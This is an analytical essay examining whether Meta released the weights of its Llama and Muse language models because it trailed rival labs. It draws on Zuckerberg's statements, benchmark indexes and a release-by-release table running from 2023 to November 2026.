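# Did Meta's Commitment to Open-Weight AI Depend on Trailing the Frontier?

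## What does it mean to say that Meta opened its models because it was behind?

On 12 October 2026 Meta launched its most capable AI model, Muse Wonder, as a closed model, which customers can use through Meta's own tools but cannot download. Three days later it published a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, for anyone to download and run. Meta's launch posts, *Muse Wonder* (2026) and *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), tie both releases to the goal of "personal superintelligence" for everybody.

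Between 2023 and 2025, Meta let people download the best language models it launched. Almost from the start, commentators said Meta gave its models away because it was behind and would stop once it caught up. People have meant different things by this claim, and only some of those meanings fit the October releases.

### Open weights, closed models and "open source"

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model, adapt it to new work or train away its safeguards. Open-weight and closed models differ in who can get the file. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines open-weight models as those whose parameters "anyone can download, run, and modify". A closed model's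 parameters are private, and outsiders can use the model only through interfaces that the developer controls.

The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse or switch the model off. A developer that releases the weights permanently gives up these controls. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that even if a developer trains its model not to hack, anyone can download the weights and retrain it to do so.

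Meta usually calls its downloadable models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of that term, has objected for years. Tech Monitor reported that the Initiative's definition for AI requires the weights, the complete source code and enough information about the training data for others to replicate the system. Meta's models do not meet this definition. The Initiative adds in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that Llama 3's licence terms alone also make it fail the older definition for ordinary software.

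Muse Spark Open has similar restrictions. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that products using the model must display "Built with Muse", that companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta, and that the conditions extend to the model's outputs. Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that Meta opened in August 2026, instead has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The licences differ a good deal, but releasing the weights is the step that matters for the question of why Meta opens some models and closes others, because no licence can bring the weights back.

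### The Llama family

Meta earned its reputation for openness with Llama. GZERO Media describes a company "feeling the heat" in early 2023, short of talent, hype and investor enthusiasm, when chief executive Mark Zuckerberg sided with AI chief Yann LeCun and released the first Llama that February. Meta meant it only for researchers, but it leaked online and developers took to it because it was free, according to Fortune (2024). Llama 2 followed in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024, Llama 3.1 (whose largest version had 405 billion parameters) in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. Llama 4 "fell significantly behind", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Meta never released the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth. Zuckerberg then created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang. The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights.

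The headline of The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* adds that it is also Meta's first model without open weights. Much of the appeal of the "behind" explanation comes from that coincidence. More narrowly, though, Muse Spark was Meta's first closed flagship. In July 2025 a Meta spokesperson had said that the company had never released everything it developed, a statement Siegler quoted with some scorn in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*.

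### Measuring "behind"

The frontier means the most capable models publicly available at a given date. A model's lag is the time between a capability first appearing in any public model and appearing in that model. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* describes the usual way to estimate lag, which is to take the best open model's score on a benchmark and find when a closed model first reached it. The same method works for a single release. If a Meta model launched in October scores 40, and the first public model to score 40 appeared in June, Meta's lag is four months.

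Most such estimates rest on one of two indexes. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from an independent testing company, averages a model's results on tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and agentic work. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, pools scores from many benchmarks and jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can place models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks.

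Neither index measures competitive position directly, and a single number hides differences between fields. On cyber tasks, AISI's testers found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Alexander puts the general gap at about six months and says it has held for several years, while the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says only that it is less than a year. These figures describe the best open model from any developer, so Meta's own lag at a given launch may be quite different.

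Converting points to months adds its own error. The best score to date stays flat for weeks, then jumps when somebody launches a strong model. If a model's score is close to one of those flat levels, even a one-point error can move the estimated lag by months. Lambert thinks that Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and that the training lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point.

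Developers also train toward the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Meta gives an example against its own interest in the Muse Wonder post. Its researchers compared Muse Spark 1.3 with the larger Muse Wonder Full on tasks they had targeted in the last stage of training and on tasks they had not. Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the Spark trend predicted from its score on the targeted ones. Two models can therefore tie on an index while one is much better at unfamiliar work. Meta attributes the difference to the larger base model, so a developer with less computing power could look closer to the frontier than it is.

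Timing is a subtler problem. An index ranks public models on the day they appear, but a company settles its release plans earlier, when it knows its own unreleased models and can only guess at everyone else's. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both hinting at significant advances in their next models as Meta prepared to launch Muse in April 2026. Where Meta expected to rank may have mattered more than where an index later placed it. Given all these sources of error, a difference of a month or two in how far two Meta releases trailed the frontier is too small to rely on.

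### Who has made the argument

The "open when behind" hypothesis is that a developer releases weights while it trails and stops as it catches up. Analytics India Magazine applied it to Meta soon after Zuckerberg's June 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, when only the first Llama was out. The article said Meta was being generous "only because LLaMa isn't where GPT-4 or PaLM are right now" and would end up as closed as OpenAI. It drew a comparison with GPT-2, which OpenAI had opened four years earlier. That is an odd precedent, because the same article describes GPT-2 as ahead of everyone else in the field. OpenAI released the model while it was leading, after holding back the largest version for some months over fears of misuse, so the case fits an explanation based on danger better than one based on a developer's rank.

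Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, made a commercial version of the argument in a column that TechCentral carried on 14 July 2025. She wrote that Llama was the model Meta "built to catch up with ChatGPT". Opening it had brought the company free development work, recruits and goodwill, she argued, and it had now served its purpose. She told readers not to be surprised if Zuckerberg announced within a year that Meta's newest models were too powerful to give away. This forecast weakens much of the later evidence, because if a cynic and a believer both expect Meta to cite safety when it closes a model, its doing so doesn't show which of them is right.

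In the same month, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler predicted that Meta would settle where he thought Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were heading, with the cutting-edge models closed and some older and smaller ones open. He returned to the subject in August 2026, when Meta opened Muse Glimmer and promised more. *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash* argues that we probably wouldn't be hearing much about "open" if Meta were in the lead, or if OpenAI and Anthropic were still far ahead. On that view, Meta turns to openness when it is behind but close enough to gain something from it. Beatrice Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), published the same day, suggests more mildly that the renewed commitment might reflect an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

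Economists have reached a more general version of this idea. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, since updated to cover events of 2026) cites Meta's switch from Llama to the closed Muse Spark as a reason to model openness as a strategic decision, with a return that depends on the developer's competitive position and prospects for future business. This does not settle whether trailing makes a company more or less likely to open its models, and a company's rank is only one part of its competitive position.

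### Two versions and a competitor

These writers agree that a model's rank matters but disagree about which models to compare it with. On the rivals version, a developer opens its models while its best one trails its rivals' best. Analytics India Magazine had this version in mind, comparing Meta with GPT-4 and PaLM. On the own-best version, a developer opens only models that are no longer its own best. Siegler's 2025 prediction is of this kind, since it depends on whether Meta has a better model of its own, not on where OpenAI ranks.

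Under the threshold explanation, an alternative to both, a developer opens models that fall below a fixed level of dangerous capability, however they rank against other models. The evidence usually cited for it is a July 2025 memo, quoted by Fortune (2025), in which Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Meta gives the same kind of reason for releasing Muse Spark Open, which it says met the thresholds that its safety framework requires for release.

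People at Meta have tended to combine the explanations. According to The Decoder, Zuckerberg answered safety concerns in the 2023 interview by saying that Llama was limited and that Google's and OpenAI's models were much larger. The first point belongs to the threshold explanation and the second to the rivals version. More than three years later, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, as Kitson reported from Bloomberg. His rule is the own-best version, and security is a threshold reason for it.

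The table gives what each account predicts. The first three rows assume that the model passes whatever safety threshold the company applies.

| Meta launches or releases… | Rivals version | Own-best version | Threshold explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| its best model, which trails its rivals' best | Open | Closed | Open |
| its best model, which is level with its rivals' best | Closed | Closed | Open |
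| a model it has already superseded | Open if Meta's best trails; closed if it is level | Open | Open |
| a model that fails a safety threshold | Open if Meta's best trails; closed if it is level | Open if superseded; closed if it is Meta's best | Closed |

"Open" under the own-best version means only that Meta may publish the weights, since nobody supposes that it publishes every old model it has.

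The top row shows that the own-best version fails for 2023 to 2025. Each main Llama release was the best model Meta had made public at the time, and Meta opened it. The own-best version can therefore only describe a policy that Meta adopted later. The rivals version cannot by itself explain why one model was closed and the other open in October 2026, because Meta's standing against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can hardly have changed between the 12th and the 15th.

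Whether a model counts as "superseded" depends on the date one picks. When Meta promised in August to open Muse Spark 1.2, that was its most advanced model on the market, as Nolan noted. If Lambert is right about what Muse Spark Open is, Meta kept the promise nine weeks later, but by then it had launched Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, so the model it opened was an older one.

The threshold explanation is hard to separate from the other two. A company's newest model is normally both its best and its most dangerous, so a safety rule and an own-best rule will usually close the same models. The threshold explanation also differs from the rivals version only if the threshold stays fixed. If Meta instead looks at marginal risk, meaning the extra danger that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools, then every comparable model already on the market lowers the risk of opening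 Meta's. A sincere safety team using that test would open models when the company trailed and hesitate when it led, and from outside its decisions would look just like the cynical version. The clearest evidence is in the bottom row of the table, above all a superseded model that fails a safety test, because a fixed threshold would keep that model closed and the own-best version would open it.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely likelier

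"Meta opened its models because it was behind" also leaves unclear whether trailing is a necessary condition for openness, a sufficient one, or both. If it is necessary, Meta opens its best model only when it trails, and one flagship opened from a level or leading position would refute this. The obvious candidate is Llama 3.1, which Zuckerberg presented in July 2024 as a match for the leading closed models. If trailing is sufficient, Meta opens whenever it trails, and one closed release from behind would refute this. Muse Spark looks like such a release, because Meta's stated aim for the family was to catch up, according to Axios, which suggests that the company did not think it had done so. The full hypothesis, that Meta is open while behind and closes on catching up, asserts both conditions, so either kind of counterexample would refute it.

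For anyone relying on Meta for open models, the claim that matters is that Meta opens models only when it is behind, since this implies that the supply ends when Meta catches up. But if Meta has never led the field, it has been behind at every launch, so every model it opened fits the claim trivially and the claim is never tested. Being behind in that sense also doesn't explain Meta's choices, because Meta was behind in the same sense when it closed Muse Spark and Muse Wonder. To explain them, the hypothesis has to be about the size of the gap, which the indexes measure badly.

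When faced with a counterexample, most people who hold the view would make the looser claim that being behind made Meta more likely to open its models. One counterexample doesn't refute that claim, but a dozen or so releases from one company can't establish it. In an invented record that fits the claim perfectly, Meta makes twelve releases, eight open ones while behind and four closed ones while level. If Meta had decided each release separately, the closed releases would match the level ones by chance only 1 time in 495, which looks like strong evidence. But the decisions weren't separate, because Meta released the Llama models under one policy and the closed Muse models under another, which arrived with a new lab and a new head. If the company decided only twice, once for openness and once against, the chance that the closed period would also be the stronger one is 1 in 2. Anything else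 that changed once in 2025, such as the budget, the plans for selling access or the danger of the models, would fit the record as well as rank does.

Evidence for the loose claim has to come from many developers. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economics paper, uses data on major model releases. It finds that a model scoring 10 points higher than the best existing open model, on a 100-point benchmark, was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open itself. This is an association across firms, and it compares each model with the best open model, whereas the rivals version of the claim uses the best model of any kind. For much of 2023 and 2024, Meta trailed OpenAI while its Llama models were among the strongest that anyone could download. Trailing OpenAI gave Meta a reason to open them under the rivals version, but Meta also opened them despite a lead over other open models that, on average,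 made developers less likely to do so.

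## What did Meta say about when it would release weights, and how did that change?

Zuckerberg has never said publicly that Meta opens its models because it trails the frontier. Since early 2024 he has described when Meta would and wouldn't open them, and some of those statements cover what the company did two years later. Closing a model under a condition announced in advance is weaker evidence that a company changed its mind.

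### 2024: open unless something changes

In January 2024 Zuckerberg said in an Instagram video that Meta was building artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. In the caption, which VentureBeat quotes, he said the plan was to "open source it responsibly". He told an interviewer at the time that Meta would generally lean toward open source as long as this made sense and was safe, but that he didn't want to be locked into a course just because he had announced it. He also acknowledged that Llama 2 hadn't led the industry and said he wanted later versions to do so eventually. So he made his broadest promise of openness while planning to catch up. We would not expect that under the rivals version, although a promise about a lead that is still years away is easy to make.

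In an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for the launch of Llama 3, Zuckerberg said he was strongly inclined to open Meta's models but hadn't "committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta would withhold a model's weights if the model showed "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and Meta thought releasing them would be irresponsible.

Patel asked what such a change would look like. Zuckerberg wouldn't name one in the abstract. He said any product can behave badly, and the question was which behaviours Meta couldn't mitigate. Patel objected that the mitigation for a language model is often extra training, which anyone with the weights can undo. His example was a future model that could look at a failed smallpox culture and explain what to change. Zuckerberg replied, "That's true," but argued that it could be just as dangerous for one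 institution to have far stronger AI than everybody else.

Zuckerberg admitted that open release weakens the mitigations his test depends on. Applied strictly, the test would rule out publishing a model's weights well before it ruled out running the same model inside WhatsApp. Zuckerberg didn't draw that conclusion. He guessed that everyday harms such as fraud and violence would remain the main worry for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after. When Patel suggested that Meta write down which findings would prevent open release, as other labs had, Zuckerberg called it a fair point but said that Meta was concentrating on present harms.

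Zuckerberg also had commercial conditions. Patel asked whether Meta would open a model that cost $10 billion to develop and was entirely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. He said Meta tends to open its infrastructure and keep its products. It had published its server designs, the industry had standardised on them, and cheaper equipment had saved the company billions. Outsiders might likewise find ways to run Llama more cheaply, and saving 10% on tens of billions of dollars would be worth a lot by itself. But if "the model ends up being more of the product itself", opening it would turn Meta's own product into a commodity, and the decision would be harder. He didn't think Meta had reached that point.

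Zuckerberg came close to the rivals version in that answer when he said that releasing Llama didn't give away "some kind of crazy advantage", especially if there were other competitive models. By the same reasoning, a release gives away more when rivals have nothing comparable, so a company that thinks this way has more reason to close its models as it pulls ahead. Zuckerberg didn't go as far as saying this.

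Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel that Romans before the emperor Augustus could conceive of peace only as a short rest before an enemy attacked again. He said investors were making a similar mistake when they assumed that Meta's openness was a temporary gap between proprietary phases. Two years later Meta closed its flagship model, which fit the investors' assumption.

People usually hold Meta to Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which accompanied Llama 3.1. He wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would spread the benefits of AI, keep power out of a few companies' hands and make deployment safer (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). He added that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would for a company that sells access to closed models. That argument holds only while Meta doesn't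 sell such access itself. He also predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from the following year, so he was again promising openness while expecting to lead. People later disagreed about whether Meta had broken its word, partly because some relied on the letter and others on the April podcast, where Zuckerberg stated the exception that Nolan cites.

Meta was more guarded with the US government. According to The Decoder, Meta argued for a "spectrum of openness" in a submission to the NTIA, a federal agency that advises on telecommunications policy, and said developers should decide how far to open their models. Meta was defending its freedom to publish weights, but this position also left it free to withhold them.

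### Spring 2025 and the Behemoth reports

In April 2025 Zuckerberg still described openness as routine. "We build what we want, and then we open-source it," he said in Patel's second interview, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, soon after the first Llama 4 models came out. Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, had more than two trillion parameters and was not yet released. Zuckerberg expected it to be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier", which is odd given that he had presented Llama 3.1 as a match for the leading closed models nine months earlier. His remarks also conflict with the rivals version, because they show that Meta was planning to open a model it expected to be roughly level with its rivals.

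Zuckerberg was unsure how an ordinary developer would use a model as large as Behemoth. He favoured distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. He told Patel that distillation could probably capture 90 or 95% of the larger model's intelligence at a tenth of the size, and that this was the whole value of Behemoth.

Zuckerberg was more suspicious of other companies that published weights, and he questioned whether they would still do so if Meta didn't. He told Patel that they had already shown what they preferred before Meta came along, and that they might be opening models only to compete with it. He cited Android as a warning because it had started out open and become more and more closed. Analytics India Magazine had said much the same about Meta two years earlier.

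At the end of June, Zuckerberg announced in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained that he was putting Meta's AI work under the new Superintelligence Labs. Quartz noted that he hadn't mentioned open source in the memo, and cited a New York Times report that Meta executives had discussed "de-investing" in Llama and possibly using closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

In July, the New York Times reported that a small group of the new lab's leaders, including Wang, had discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of developing a closed model. OODA Loop's *Meta's New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes* attributes this to two people with knowledge of the matter. Mezha, drawing on the same reporting, adds that Meta had finished training Behemoth and had planned to release it months before, but kept delaying because engineers doubted that it improved enough on earlier models.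 Siegler pointed out that Meta hadn't made a final decision, and suspected that insiders who wanted to keep Llama open were leaking the debate to put pressure on the company's leaders.

If those accounts are right, the lab's leaders considered closing Meta's best model just after its largest open model had disappointed them, and their concern was performance. The simple "open when behind" hypothesis predicts the opposite, since a company that falls further behind should have more reason to stay open. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that the leaders were giving up on a failed product and planning a better one, which they would want to keep closed.

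In a statement quoted by Siegler, a Meta spokesperson told the New York Times that the company's position on open source was "unchanged". Meta planned to continue releasing "leading open source models" and expected to keep training a mix of open and closed ones. This accurately described Meta's past practice, but the spokesperson did not address the news that its next flagship might be the first to stay closed.

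### The letter and the earnings call of 30 July 2025

Two weeks later, Zuckerberg published Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter that mentions open source once. He writes that the world should share the benefits of superintelligence "as broadly as possible", but warns of "novel safety concerns". He says Meta will have to be rigorous about reducing those risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". Even so, he argues that a free society requires Meta to empower people as much as possible.

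The first and last sentences don't concern weights, though most readers took them as balancing the third, and in tone they do. A company can share the *benefits* of superintelligence through an app, and Zuckerberg ends the letter by describing Meta's ability to deliver technology "to billions of people across our products". A year earlier he had argued that people needed downloadable models in particular. All the generous statements in the 2025 letter are compatible with Meta publishing no such models.

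The limiting sentence is also vague. It applies to superintelligence, which Zuckerberg thought was in sight but not yet built, so it gives no reason to close the models Meta had at the time. He names no test or level of capability. His phrase "what we choose to open source" also assumes that Meta will keep open-sourcing something. In April 2024 he had described an exception that a particular discovery would trigger, but now he described a general attitude, which outsiders cannot check.

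Zuckerberg gave investors a fuller explanation that afternoon, when JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked whether his thinking about open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought larger returns on its spending. According to the transcript, Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said he didn't think it had "particularly changed". He expected Meta to keep sharing leading open models and to withhold some models. He said some models were becoming too big for most other people to use, so Meta would have to wrestle with whether sharing them was helpful or was "primarily helping competitors". He then raised the safety concerns from his letter.

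Two of those three reasons are missing from the letter, and both depart from what he had said before. In April he had treated Behemoth's size as a problem Meta could solve for developers through distillation, but by July he gave it as a reason not to publish. In 2024 he had said that a release gave away little because competitors already had good models, but now he worried about helping them. The two new reasons support each other, because if only companies with enormous data centres can run a model, they are the ones who gain from its release. But a rival with a better model gains little from a worse one, so the worry makes most sense for a model at or near the frontier, which Meta didn't have.

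Zuckerberg's caution was therefore about how Meta would treat models it had yet to build, at a time when he plainly regarded the company as behind. On the same call he said that Meta was still working on Llama 4.1 and 4.2, and that its next generation would "push the frontier in the next year or so". At most, his July 2025 statements show Meta preparing to close its models if it caught up, rather than closing them after it had. Olson had predicted roughly this two weeks earlier, though she expected the announcement to come with a new model.

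Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* said Zuckerberg acknowledged a possible shift but played it down. A columnist at Advisor Perspectives (2025) called the change a "critical pivot" and thought Zuckerberg had strongly hinted that Meta would close its personal superintelligence to outsiders. The columnist accepted that the sentence about care was about safety, but thought it also mattered for the business.

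In December 2025 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Meta was building a model code-named Avocado, which it might launch the following spring as a closed model and sell access to. Meta had not announced any such plan. A few months later MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* described growing speculation that Meta would abandon its open strategy, and mentioned a March New York Times report about delays.

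### 2026: from "hope" to "resume"

On 6 April 2026 Axios reported that Meta would eventually offer open versions of its new models, and that Wang had indicated that some of the largest would stay proprietary. Axios thought the plan looked like a hedge that would let Meta be open enough to win over developers while keeping its biggest models closed where they gave it an advantage.

Muse Spark came out two days later, and Meta didn't publish the weights. Outsiders could use it in Meta's apps, and a few selected partners got a private preview of an API. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, observed that this made it more restricted than rivals' paid models. Meta wrote in a blog post that it *hoped* to open-source future versions, whereas nine months earlier its spokesperson had said that it *planned* to continue releasing leading open models.

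Kahn reports that Meta described Muse Spark at launch as "small and fast by design", so it can't have withheld the weights because the model was too big for anyone else to run. The remaining reasons from the earnings call are competition and safety.

Meta's stated hope of releasing later versions is hard to reconcile with safety as the reason for withholding the first Muse Spark, at least if safety means a fixed limit on dangerous capability. Later versions of a model are usually more capable, so a limit that ruled out releasing the first Muse Spark would rule out releasing its successors too, unless Meta found better safeguards. Patel's 2024 objection applies to any safeguard that someone with the weights can train away. The hope makes more sense if Meta meant to release smaller versions, or to release a version once it had a better model.

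On 10 August Zuckerberg published a much longer letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that now that Superintelligence Labs was running, Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". The word "resume" implies that Meta had stopped releasing them, although its public line until then had been that its position was unchanged and that it would continue. Fortune (2026) wrote more gently that the commitment to open weights had "blurred".

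He also gave a new reason, that the lab had been young and was now working, which has nothing to do with danger or rank. That may explain why no open model appeared while the lab was being set up, but it doesn't explain why Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark after finishing the model and making it available to the public. Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day he made the promise and said that the weights of a version of Muse Spark would follow in the coming weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) treated the pledge as confirmation of what Axios had reported in April.

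In much of the August letter, Zuckerberg argues that AI is safest when many people have it, and he writes that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. In a September interview for the Sources podcast, he complained that some labs were training more advanced models "and then not even releasing them", as reported in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He was objecting to models that nobody outside the lab can use at all, so a closed-weight model that Meta offers to billions of people meets his standard. In the same interview he said, "It's not that everything we do is open source either."

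Zuckerberg also wrote in Meta's August letter that the company's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This is closer to the written test that Patel had asked for, though Zuckerberg didn't publish the criteria in the letter or say whether they would be stricter for open releases than for closed ones. In a passage about America's lead over other countries, he wrote that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because developers copy each other's innovations within months. In 2024 he had thought that Meta gave up very little by giving a model away. A two-month lead is presumably valuable to a company too, and the natural policy would then be to open a model once the two months are up. Muse Spark Open fits that policy, since Meta had already surpassed it when it released the weights. One case can't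 establish a rule, but the passage is the closest Zuckerberg's letters come to an argument for opening only older models.

### A reversal, or a condition that was always there?

Meta says that nothing fundamental has changed. The record supports this in one respect, since Zuckerberg never promised to release everything. In April 2024, when Meta was releasing the weights of every flagship model, he said in a widely heard interview what might make him stop. People who accuse him of breaking an unconditional promise are remembering the tone of his July 2024 letter.

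"Not everything" is compatible with almost any release policy, though. In 2024, Meta was publishing its best models, and the phrase referred to a hypothetical future model and whatever else the company had kept private. By 2026, it included the best model, and Meta was promising to release "some" of the rest. If this change came from a condition Meta had held all along, something must have triggered it.

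Judging by Zuckerberg's own statements, his 2024 safety condition poorly explains why Meta closed its models. In neither the 2025 letter nor the 2026 letter does he say that a Meta model has undergone the "qualitative change" he described to Patel. Wang has given safety reasons for particular decisions, which need to be checked against Meta's evaluations. But in the August letter Zuckerberg was, if anything, more relaxed about danger than he had been two years earlier. He proposed that labs keep reducing the risk of biological and chemical weapons and adjust their strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". In 2024 he would have withheld the weights once a dangerous ability was found, before anybody used it.

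The commercial condition fits better. Zuckerberg had warned that opening a model would be harder to justify if the model became the product, and by September 2026 Meta was selling a subscription to an agent built on the Muse models, according to The Next Web. On this reading, Meta kept its principle, which had always been to open a model when doing so helped Meta. Even so, its default changed between 2024 and 2026 from opening models to keeping them closed.

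None of these statements makes openness conditional on Meta's rank, although rank affects how much Meta loses by releasing weights, and Zuckerberg's remarks about competitors show that he was considering that loss. The timing fits poorly with the explanation based on rivals, because he promised openness in 2024 while predicting that Meta would lead, and announced caution in 2025 while Meta trailed. Companies do act on where they expect to be, but in both July 2024 and July 2025 Zuckerberg expected Meta to reach the frontier within about a year, and he drew opposite conclusions. Expected rank can explain the difference only if he believed the second forecast more than the first. By July 2025 he had just hired a new team and committed far more money to computing, which gave him new reasons for confidence. But he also had a new reason for doubt, since he has since admitted to the Sources podcast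 that with Llama 4 Meta was "off the trajectory that we needed to be on".

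## How far behind was Meta each time it opened or closed a model?

Meta trailed at least one rival at each of its thirteen major language model releases from February 2023 to November 2026, seven of them open and six closed. This count leaves out smaller Llama updates such as Llama 3.3, all of which were open. The rivals version of the hypothesis fits the five Llama releases well but the eight Muse releases poorly. Every Llama release contradicts the own-best version, but no Muse release does.

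### A scale that keeps changing

In April 2026 the first Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the leaders scored 57, a gap of five points. In November Muse Wonder scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 21 points. The two gaps are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index several times in between.

The same model can therefore have very different scores. Muse Spark scored 52 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), but by July it had 43 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in its strongest setting when Meta launched it in September, and Artificial Analysis now gives it 37. Muse Glimmer scored 35 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), and its current score on Artificial Analysis' page is 6.

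Rebuilding the index also changes the distance between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led Muse Spark by five points on the April scale and by eight on the July scale (51 against 43). The effect was larger in October. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that Wonder Full scored 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index. Opus 5.5 scored 58 again and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50, so Wonder Full can't have scored more than 50. Its gap to the leader grew from two points to at least eight with no change to the model.

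Artificial Analysis had dropped questions that no longer separated the best models. It removed 30 of the 70 problems in a physics benchmark called CritPt v2, for example, because seven frontier models had solved them on all five attempts. Questions that every strong model answers correctly bring the models' scores closer together, so removing them widens the gaps. Version 5 also draws 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers, which gives developers less to train toward. It is probably the better measure of ability, but the version in use when Meta made each decision is better for testing Meta's motives, because it is closer to what Meta could see at the time.

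Each gap in the table comes from a single version of the index, so scores in different rows can't be compared. The rivals version also needs a cutoff between "behind" and "level", which its supporters have never specified. One column counts any gap as behind, and another counts a gap of five points or fewer as level. The second cutoff favors the hypothesis because it turns Muse Spark from a case against it into a case for it.

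| Release | Weights | Position against the best rival | Meta's best public model? | Rivals version (any gap is behind) | Rivals version (5 points or fewer is level) | Own-best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, February 2023 | Open to researchers, then leaked | No shared score; GPT-4 followed within three weeks | Yes | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Open | Behind GPT-4, then 4 months old | Yes | Fits | Fits | Fails |
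| Llama 3, April 2024 | Open | Behind GPT-4, then 13 months old | Yes | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Open | Level with GPT-4, then 16 months old; behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Open; Behemoth withheld | No reasoning model, 7 months after OpenAI's first | Yes | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | Closed | 52 against 57 | Yes | Fails | Fits | Fits |
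| Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July 2026 | Closed | 51 against 60 | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August 2026 | Closed | 54 against 61 | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| Muse Glimmer, 10 August 2026 | Open | 22 points below Muse Spark 1.2, which trailed by 7 | No | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| *Promise to open 1.2, 10 August 2026 (not counted)* | Promised | Trailed by 7 | Yes | Fits | Fits | Fails |
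| Muse Spark 1.3, 2 September 2026 | Closed; later release undecided | 61 against 66 | Yes | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full, 12 October 2026 | Closed | Wonder Full 56 against 58 | Yes | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| Muse Spark Open, 15 October 2026 | Open | Probably a point below Muse Spark 1.2; Meta's best trailed by 2 | No | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| Muse Ember, 9 November 2026 | Closed | 36 against at least 58; Meta's best trailed by at least 8 | No | Fails | Fails | Fits, though opening it would have fitted too |
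| Releases that fit | | | | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 8 of 13 |

### Where the Llama models stood

No single index compares all five Llama releases with their rivals at the time. A useful substitute is WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, with Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so Llama 2 and Llama 3 still trailed it on this test when they came out 4 and 13 months later. SemiAnalysis calls the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier.

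Llama 1 is a weak test because it reached people other than researchers only through a leak. If it counts as a restricted release, it contradicts the rivals version and supports the own-best version, since Meta would have been restricting its best model while trailing its rivals.

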